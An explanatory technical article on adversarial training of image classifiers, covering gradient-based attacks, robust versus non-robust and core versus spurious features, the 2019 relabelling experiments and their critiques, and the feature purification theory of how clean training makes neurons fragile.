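# Adversarial training, robust features and dataset bias: what networks learn and how it affects out-of-distribution performance

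## What is adversarial training, and which features could a network learn?

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an attack has slightly altered to make the network err. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, which can lose nearly all their accuracy to changes that no person would notice. Training on altered images makes a network much harder to fool in this way. Researchers disagree about its other effects, including whether it makes the network more accurate on images from a camera, hospital or habitat that its training set did not include.

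### Classifiers, neurons and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier's output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

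The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of examples. Clean training is gradient descent on unaltered examples.

A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel value by a separate weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product w·x of the weights w and the image x. It then adds a constant b and applies an activation function, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With the ReLU, the neuron's output is max(0, w·x + b). Because w has one entry per pixel, it defines a direction in the space of images. Among images of equal length as vectors, the neuron responds most to the one that points in the same direction as w, and not at all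 to those that point far enough away from it. Neurons in later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier layers.

In this literature, a feature is any pattern in the input whose strength one can express as a number, such as how furry an image looks. Each neuron computes a feature, and combinations of neurons compute others.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect using only the dot product. Adding a perturbation δ to an image changes a neuron's sum by w·δ. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. The sum rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If there are n pixel values and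 the weights have average size m, the sum rises by ε·m·n. This total grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each pixel value stays the same. In the 3,072-value image, changing every value by one brightness level is invisible to the eye but shifts the sum by 3,072 times the average weight size.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this to a whole network. It holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by this attack. Training on a mixture of clean and altered digits reduced its error on such images to 17.9%.

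The perturbation budget ε needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one region leaves less of the budget for the rest. The same ε therefore allows changes of very different sizes under the two norms. A change of ε to each of d values has an ℓ2 length of √d·ε, which is about 55ε for 3,072 values. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the factor √d to make the two kinds of attack comparable.

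### The training objective, and one step of it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Clean training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

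Here x is an image, y its label, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

In each training step, the program takes a batch of images and moves each to a random point within the budget. To attack the images, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a small amount in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. It repeats this several times, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of 2 brightness levels each, within a total budget of 8 levels out of 255. Finally, the program computes the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as in clean training. It then attacks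 the next batch using the updated weights.

Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient at the worst perturbation found, although changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the case for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values were similar. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training.

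For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, one can solve the inner maximum exactly, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. The clean loss depends on the margin y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is correct. An ℓ∞ attacker reduces that margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each pixel i therefore adds, on average,

wᵢ·E[y·xᵢ] − ε|wᵢ|

to the worst-case margin. The first term is the pixel's link with the label, and the second is what the attacker can take away. If the link is weaker than ε, any weight on that pixel lowers the average worst-case margin. The expression is the same for a pixel on a bird's wing and for one in the lake behind it.

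### Three kinds of accuracy, and three kinds of shift

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images from the training distribution that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when each image is given the worst perturbation within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because no attack is sure to find the worst perturbation. Clean accuracy can be much higher than robust accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture had a clean accuracy of 95.2% when trained on clean images.

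Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. In the notation of *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), the examples for training come from a distribution μ_train, and the average loss that matters is the one over μ_test, with μ_train ≠ μ_test. Much depends on how the two differ:

- **Corruptions** degrade the image: blur, noise, heavy compression, changed contrast.
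- **New styles or domains** show the same classes in an unfamiliar form, such as sketches after training on photographs.
- **Correlation shift** keeps familiar patterns but changes their link with the label. In Colored MNIST the digits are red or green. Colour goes strongly with the label in the training data, and the link is reversed in the test data.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines part of this precisely. A pattern z that does not determine the label contributes to diversity shift, the category that covers new styles, if it occurs in only one of the two datasets. It contributes to correlation shift if it occurs in both but the probability of a label given z differs between them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division. Real datasets can mix the two kinds of shift, and not always visibly. ImageNet-V2, a second test set for the large collection of labelled photographs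 called ImageNet, looks virtually indistinguishable from the original, but Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between them. They also found that most training methods designed for OOD data beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. A claim that a method "improves OOD performance" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind was tested.

### Robust or not, core or spurious

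Two properties of a feature matter here, and the first is its robustness to attack. A robust feature still predicts the label after any perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but a perturbation within the budget can make it predict another class.

The other property is whether the feature determines the label. Ye and colleagues assume a fixed labelling function that assigns labels using some features and ignores the rest. For example, it labels a picture of an airplane "airplane" whatever the plane's colour, and whether it is flying or on the ground. The features the function uses are core features. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data without determining it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) define spurious features in terms of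 probability, as features that carry no further information about the label once the core features are known.

Since neither property implies the other, there are four combinations.

| | **Core: determines the label** | **Spurious: only correlates with it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust: survives small changes** | The outline of a bird | Water behind the bird |
| **Non-robust: small changes can reverse it** | A hairline crack in an X-rayed bone | Traces of JPEG compression |

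The water example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The background is a robust feature because turning a lake into a forest takes far more than a few brightness levels per pixel, but it does not make a bird a water bird. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical markings on photographs of skin and chest drains in X-rays among the visible cues that diagnostic models have exploited. The hairline crack is a made-up example, but it shows that a fragile pattern can be the right one to use, because the crack settles whether the bone is broken even though an attacker could plausibly paint it over within a small perturbation budget.

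Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that image models retain information about compression and camera type that people generally cannot see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested whether models retain this information because it is linked to the labels. They recompressed the ImageNet training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied the strength of the link. When the link was strong, networks trained on the images did worse on the original test images and better on test images compressed by the same class-by-class rule, which shows that they used compression as a spurious feature. Placing this feature in the bottom row is an inference from how faint the traces are, since these experiments changed compression settings and did not search for the worst perturbation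 within a budget.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget, and whether it is core depends on the task. A large enough budget makes even the outline of a bird non-robust, and water would be a core feature for a habitat classifier. Some adversarial examples don't involve a feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

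### What the training selects, and what a shift tests

Adversarial training selects for robust features because its loss penalises features that the attacker can reverse. The clean loss, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, rewards any feature that predicts the label, robust or not. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a direct test in small networks on synthetic data, where the experimenters decided in advance which features were non-robust. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those features in every setting tested, including settings in which clean training dropped none. In real images, the non-robust features are not known in advance, so it is harder to establish that they are the ones being dropped.

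Nothing in the adversarial training objective selects for core features. Suppose that 95% of the birds in a training set appear against the expected background, and a classifier uses only the background. Its clean accuracy is 95%, and so is its robust accuracy if the perturbation budget is too small to make one background look like the other. It scores 50% on a test set where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and 5% on one where 95% of the birds appear against the unexpected background. A classifier that relied only on a faint core feature would have a robust accuracy near zero but lose no accuracy when the backgrounds change.

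That second classifier might well fail on blurred images, so OOD performance depends largely, but not entirely, on whether features are core. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) note that fragility under attack does not by itself imply fragility under other changes, and they measured both. On one set of tissue images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.89% to 45.78%. Corruptions affect fine pixel detail, much as attacks do. The experiment did not test what happens when the link between a background and a label changes.

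A "biased labelling function" can mean two things. The first is that the labels correlate with an average direction of the inputs. If each image is multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and the mean over the dataset is not zero, a neuron whose weights point in the direction of that mean gains some predictive signal. *Feature Purification* (2020) relies on this meaning in its theory that clean training leaves small dense mixtures in the neurons' weights, which are components spread over very many features at once. The second meaning is that the labels correlate with an attribute that does not determine the class, such as a water background. Wang and colleagues measure the strength of that link as the probability that the attribute agrees with the label. Photographs of birds cut out and pasted on plain white would have no misleading background, but they could easily be biased in the first sense,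 because the mean water bird and the mean land bird differ in shape. In Waterbirds, the labelling rule is sound, and the bias comes from which pictures went into the dataset.

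## Do datasets contain useful patterns that tiny changes destroy?

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise partly from the data. They proposed that image datasets contain non-robust features, which help to classify new images but which tiny changes can destroy, and that networks trained on clean images learn these along with robust features. This would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile patterns from similar images. Another common explanation is that the model has overfitted its training images or behaves erratically on inputs unlike them, in which case better training would fix the defect.

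### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They rescale each feature f so that its mean over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

and γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x. A feature is useful but non-robust if the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative.

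Suppose every image consists of two numbers. In class +1, the first number averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In class −1, the averages are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. After rescaling, both features have a usefulness of 0.71, because usefulness depends only on the gap between the classes relative to the spread. If an attacker moves either number by 0.2 toward the other class, the first feature's usefulness falls to 0.57 and the second's to −0.71.

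Ilyas and colleagues analysed a setting of this kind, in which each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. If the numbers vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which here gives weights of 1 and 10. For a slightly simplified version of adversarial training, they proved that the classifier keeps the same means but replaces each variance σ² with

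σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the perturbation budget. At 1/λ = 0.1, the two weights become about 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile number still counts, but it no longer dominates.

### Filtering the images through a robust network

Nobody can list the features in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. They first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of ε = 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255.

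The layer just before the output holds the features that the robust network uses to classify. For each training image x, the researchers picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its activations in that layer close to those of x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. Because the starting image was chosen at random, anything in it that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. They then ran clean training on this "robustified" set and tested the new network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a cleanly trained network in place of the robust one.

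| **Training method and images** | **Clean accuracy** | **Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25** | **Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean training, images filtered through the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Clean training, images filtered through the cleanly trained network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

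The third row matters most because its network withstood many attacks despite never seeing one during training. Whether clean training makes a network fragile therefore depends on the images. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the network that filtered the images, so the filtered images do not simply encode that network's weights.

Much of the robustness was still lost, and stronger or larger attacks leave even less of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, against networks trained on such sets and measured a robust accuracy of 18.93% at ε = 0.5. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a replication using the ℓ∞ norm. Robust accuracy was 42.2% when each pixel value could change by up to 3 levels, but only 2.0% at 8 levels, compared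 with 61.6% for direct adversarial training at 8 levels.

The replication also points to a reason. Most successful attacks on the new network at 8 levels also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same filtered images, which suggests that the attacks manipulated shared fragile features rather than flaws specific to one network. Filtering had not permanently removed these features. A robust pattern can contain fragile parts that also predict the label, and clean training on the filtered images does not favor the whole pattern over its parts. The training images therefore influence a network's robustness but cannot easily guarantee it.

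### Images that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment instead tries to leave only fragile patterns linked to the labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network cleanly on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class t and used 100 steps of PGD, within the same budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the image as t. They stored the perturbed image with the label t, so a photograph of a bird perturbed slightly towards "cat" was labelled "cat" in the new dataset. Finally, they trained a new network cleanly on this dataset and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

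When target classes were chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, it scored 87.9%, while a network trained on the original images scored 96.6%. Almost all of the new network's training labels would look wrong to a person.

In a second version, they gave each class the label of the next one in the list, so birds were labelled "cat" and cats "deer". Accuracy on the true labels fell to 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the ImageNet subset. These lower figures are the stronger evidence, for a reason that came out when the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with the authors' replies, in August 2019.

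In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues consider a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them. The attack then shifts the feature towards each image's assigned label, so cats labelled "cat" move to 1.1 and dogs labelled "cat" move to −0.9. The feature now averages 0.1 among images labelled "cat". A network could learn from this faint but correct clue without using any fragile pattern.

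Swapping the labels by a fixed rule prevents this. Every image labelled "cat" now shows a dog, with the feature at −0.9, so a network that relies on the feature will label real cats as dogs. To score well on the true labels, it has to rely on some other feature that the small perturbation reversed.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the first route contributes. Goh took ten linear features from an adversarially trained linear classifier, because the robustness of linear features can be verified exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images when trained on the randomly labelled set and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for the ImageNet subset, and their CIFAR-10 result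 was 63.3%. The share that leaked may therefore be larger than the comparison implies, and a non-linear classifier might well find more. Goh nevertheless concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with the fixed-rule set.

Two further checks support that reading. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the fixed-rule network on the shifted labels, where a cat counts as a "deer". It scored 16.2% on these and 43.7% on the true labels, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible animals. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Perturbations within the budget could seldom change the robust network's prediction, so they contained little information about the target class. The new network therefore learned to match the visible objects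 to the wrong labels.

They also trained five architectures on a fixed-rule set made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a cleanly trained network of that architecture. We would expect this if attacks transfer between networks because the networks share fragile features.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples for which the experiment fails. The idea was to fool one network while leaving the others alone. Nakkiran trained a target network f and ten more networks fᵢ of the same design, each from a different random start, and searched within the budget for an image that minimises

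L(f, x, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the true one. The first term draws the target network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one.

With changes of up to 8 levels per value, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. A newly trained network that was not used in the search gave the intended wrong answer for only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule relabelling. A network trained on the non-transferring attacks scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned nothing about the target classes from the perturbations.

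When Nakkiran ran the same experiment with ordinary PGD attacks, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. It had learned from the perturbations, but more from the visible objects, whereas the reverse was true of Ilyas and colleagues' network. Nakkiran used a different norm, a larger perturbation limit and a smaller architecture, so the preference for fragile features over robust ones evidently varies between setups.

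Nakkiran's toy dataset shows how a network can become fragile even when the images contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet-18 was trained to fit 10,000 such images almost perfectly, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on nearly all test images. The network had still been robust after a single pass over the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to learn small exceptions throughout the space of images, and an attacker could reach one from almost any image.

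Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so repairing defects in models would not eliminate the problem. They had not meant that every adversarial example does so, or that the dataset is the only cause. They added that the non-transferring attacks fit their theory of transfer, since other networks don't learn useful features when trained on these attacks.

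That leaves open how common each kind is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this by testing each successful attack on four more networks of the same design. If their average output barely changes, the attack exploited a blind spot specific to the original network. On CIFAR-10, this was true of 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1 level, 39.6% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8. A stricter cut-off for "barely" lowers the first figure to 23.1%, but the trend remains clear. Blind spots matter most for the smallest perturbations, while at the budgets common in this literature PGD mostly manipulates features that the networks share.

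Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the attacked image also affects the two kinds of attack differently. The network still gave the target label for 95.1% of ordinary PGD attacks, but it returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of attacks built by Nakkiran's method.

### The trouble with the definition

Nakkiran objected that the definition is vacuous. A feature is any function of the image, so for every robust feature there is another function that gives the same values on all real images but very different values on slightly altered versions of them. By the formulas above, this second function is useful and non-robust. Every dataset therefore contains non-robust features, and their existence reveals nothing about the data.

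For a linear feature, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times a measure of fragility. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh plotted usefulness against fragility for the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions along which the images vary as features. None of these directions was both useful and fragile. The fine-grained ones were the most fragile, but they were also the least useful.

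Goh could still construct useful, non-robust features in two ways. The first was to add up many fragile directions, each almost useless alone, with signs that match their slight correlations with the label. The sum predicts the label fairly well but remains fragile. The second was to mix a useful robust direction with a useless fragile one. This mixture also satisfies the definition, but only because of contamination, since all of its predictive power comes from the robust direction and the fragile one adds only noise.

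Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definitions allow contaminated features, but replied that their experiment excludes them. In the fixed-rule set, a perturbation would reverse only the noise in such a feature. The predictive part would still match the original object, so it would be paired with the wrong label. A network trained on the set would then fail on the true labels, but theirs scored 43.7%. Their reply seems right, and it means that the claim rests more on the relabelling experiment than on the definitions. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two constructions an open problem.

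### What a perturbation contains

Later theory explains how an image with the wrong label can teach the right one. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights barely move during training. They proved that for such a network, with the simplest loss, the perturbation of an image x points along

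(1/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ

plus a small remainder. The sum runs over all N training images xₖ with labels yₖ = ±1, and Φ is a positive weight that depends on how x and xₖ lie relative to each other. If Φ were constant, this would be proportional to the label-weighted mean of the training images, the quantity that is not zero when a labelling function is biased in the first of the two senses distinguished earlier.

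The attacker adds a small amount of this sum to the image when the target label is +1 and subtracts it when the label is −1. Training on the result multiplies each perturbation by its target label again, so the signs cancel and every example pushes the new network in roughly the direction that the clean images would have. Kumano and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two networks then agree on any input far enough from the decision boundary. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the images, but it requires a width that grows with the square of the number of pixels, so the networks it covers are very different from the deep networks in the experiments. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation of the relabelling result, in which perturbations combine useful features that interfere with one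 another because the network has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

The sum in the formula contains whatever differs on average between the two classes in the training images, including differences that come from dataset bias. If most of the water birds appear in front of lakes, the sum includes some of the lake background as well as the birds.

### Do fragile features help in other kinds of learning?

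Li and colleagues doubted that a pattern counts as a useful feature merely because it helps a classifier, since a meaningless mark stamped on every image of a class would also help. They proposed that a useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, and tried three methods that use no labels. One trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They used each method to train networks on images filtered through either a robust or a cleanly trained classifier, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on the original images.

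Their summary score is the worst such ratio over the three methods and ordinary classification. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Attacks transferred well between classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

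That conclusion requires more of a feature than Ilyas and colleagues did. An image filtered through a cleanly trained network still looks like the random photograph it started from. A method that trains without labels is likely to learn that photograph's visible content, which is unrelated to the assigned label, rather than the faint pattern on top, so low scores would be expected even if the pattern were a real property of the class. The hairline crack in an X-ray would probably score badly too, since a network can fill in most of the missing patches of a bone without it. The results do rule out a stronger reading of the 2019 paper, that non-robust features are as informative as robust ones for every purpose.

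### Test images from the same source

The relabelling experiments of 2019 measured accuracy only on test images that share a source with the training images. A partial exception is CIFAR-10.1, a later test set for the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network trained with random labels scored 55% on it and the one trained with the fixed rule scored 44%. This is good evidence against mere overfitting to the old test set. But CIFAR-10.1 was collected from the same large web collection as CIFAR-10, using a similar procedure, so a bias in that collection could easily appear in both.

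An example that Engstrom and colleagues used for a different purpose illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, and labels a horse in a green field "frog". A second network trained on such labels will learn to connect green with frogs, which will raise its score on a test set where frogs tend to sit on green. The relabelling experiment works in the same way. The second network learns whatever patterns the first one used, and they improve its test score if they are still linked to the label in the test set. This could happen as easily with a faint trace of JPEG compression that happened to go with one class as with a faint marking on a frog's skin.

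Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling on five sets of small medical images. A network trained only on perturbations towards random labels reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images in nine classes, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh measured, because the labels were random. When the test images were blurred, noisy or compressed, accuracy fell to slightly above chance on every set except the X-rays.

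So fragile features often fail when image quality drops. This does not show that they are dataset bias, because blur erases fine tissue detail as thoroughly as the trace of a particular scanner. Images of the same diseases from another hospital would separate the two cases better, because the tissue detail should still predict the diagnosis there and the scanner trace probably would not. Mouton and colleagues note that their study lacks a test on independently sourced data.

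## How does clean training put a fragile direction into each neuron?

The relabelling experiments show that cleanly trained networks rely on fragile patterns, but not how those patterns get into the weights. In *Feature Purification*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved for one simplified case that gradient descent on clean data can give each neuron a useful feature plus a faint blend of nearly all the other features, and that these blends together make the network easy to fool. Because their data are artificial, they could follow the weights from the random start to the end of training.

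### Images built from a few features

Each input is a list of d numbers of the form

x = Mz + ξ

The matrix M has d columns, M₁ to M_d, and each column is a feature. The columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The vector z holds the strength of each feature in this input, and ξ is random noise. Researchers call this the sparse coding model because nearly all the entries of z are zero. Similarly, a photograph contains only a few of the many edges, textures and parts that photographs can contain. In a plain-language account of the work, Microsoft Research describes the model as widely used for real images and text.

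About k of the d entries of z are active, meaning non-zero, and k lies roughly between d^(1/3) and d^(1/2). A typical active entry is 1/√k or −1/√k, with equal probability, so an input without noise has a length of about 1.

The labelling function is

y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and w* is a fixed vector whose entries all have similar sizes. If every entry of w* is 1, the label is +1 when the positive entries of z outweigh the negative ones, and −1 otherwise. Every feature bears on the label, and none dominates.

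The dense direction, Mw*, is the sum of all d features, each multiplied by its entry in w*. Because the features are at right angles to each other, the dot product of Mw* with an input equals ⟨w*, z⟩ plus some noise, so its sign usually gives the label. Mw* also points approximately along the label-weighted mean of the inputs, so the labelling function is biased in the first of the two senses described earlier.

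A linear classifier with weights Mw* would therefore be accurate but extremely fragile. Suppose d = 10,000 and every entry of w* is 1, so that Mw* has length 100. A perturbation of length 0.01 along Mw* changes each feature by only 0.0001, but it changes the classifier's output by 1, which is about the size of its typical output.

A network can be much more robust if each feature has its own neuron with a threshold. A change of 0.0001 can't switch on a neuron that outputs zero for inputs well below 1/√k, so nearly all of the perturbation has no effect. Robust networks therefore exist for these data, so Allen-Zhu and Li could ask whether clean training finds one.

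### The network

Their network has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)]

and the sign of f(x) is its answer. Each neuron i compares the sum ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ with a threshold b. If the sum lies between −b and b, the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise it is "on", and outputs the sum, moved towards zero by b.

Training changes only the weights wᵢ. They start as tiny random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. Weight decay also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The network adds up the neurons' outputs without trainable output weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li raise the threshold by hand as the weights grow.

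### First phase: neurons win features

Before training, each neuron's random weights overlap slightly with every feature, and by chance with some more than others. Among 10,000 random overlaps, the largest is nearly four times the typical size. An input that contains the feature with the largest overlap is more likely than other inputs to push the neuron's sum above its threshold.

An example changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is on, so the examples that train the neuron contain its favoured feature unusually often. The neuron's overlap with that feature therefore grows faster than its overlap with others. This makes the neuron respond to the feature more selectively, so the feature becomes even more common among the examples that train it. Meanwhile, the rising threshold keeps the neuron off when the feature is absent. The random initial weights determine which feature the neuron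 has specialised in by the end of this phase.

The overlap must also start with the right sign. If w*ⱼ is positive, training pushes the overlap upwards, so only a neuron that starts with a positive overlap can win feature j. The network has somewhat more neurons than features, so every feature very probably has a winning neuron. Some neurons win several features and others none, but it is simplest to picture one neuron per feature.

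If training stopped there, each neuron would contain little besides its own feature, and the network would be close to the robust one described above.

### Second phase: each neuron gathers a little of everything

The second phase follows from the formula for a gradient step. When a neuron is on, one example changes its weights by

η·s·y·x

where η is the learning rate and s = 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))). The factor s is always between 0 and 1, and it is largest when the network is wrong. To find how far the step moves the weights towards the dense direction, take its dot product with Mw*:

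η·s·(y⟨w*, z⟩ + y⟨Mw*, ξ⟩)

The label y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, so y⟨w*, z⟩ equals the absolute value |⟨w*, z⟩|, which is never negative. The noise term is positive about as often as negative, so it roughly averages out. Every example that activates the neuron therefore tends to push its weights towards Mw*, whichever feature the neuron has specialised in.

Training does not push neurons steadily along most other directions. Suppose that w*₁ = w*₂ and that a neuron has won feature 3. Its steps along M₁ − M₂ cancel over many examples because features 1 and 2 predict the label equally well, but its steps along M₁ + M₂, or along the sum of all the features, do not.

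Counting how often each feature occurs gives the size of this mixture. A neuron that has won feature j is on only when feature j is active. Among those inputs, feature j is always present, but any other given feature is present in only a fraction k/d of them. When present, each feature has about the same average link with the label. The neuron therefore picks up k/d times as much of every other feature as of its own. Weight decay shrinks all parts of the weights in proportion, so it stops their growth without changing this ratio. With the neuron's own feature scaled to 1, the result is

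wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d)·Mw*

The second term is the dense mixture. Its coefficient on any one feature is tiny, but it contains all d of them.

### What Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 state

The counting argument is only a sketch. Allen-Zhu and Li's Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 make it rigorous for large d. They cover networks trained from a random start, for long enough, on a number of clean examples that is at least some fixed power of d. With high probability, such a network has three properties, in which o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as d grows:

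- Its clean accuracy is nearly perfect: Pr[sign f(x) = y] ≥ 1 − o(1).
- Its robust accuracy is nearly zero: Pr[sign f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ τ] ≤ o(1). This holds once the budget τ exceeds about √d/k², up to factors that grow slowly with d.
- Each neuron's weights consist of a few features at most with large coefficients, plus a mixture of all the others with coefficients of order k/d.

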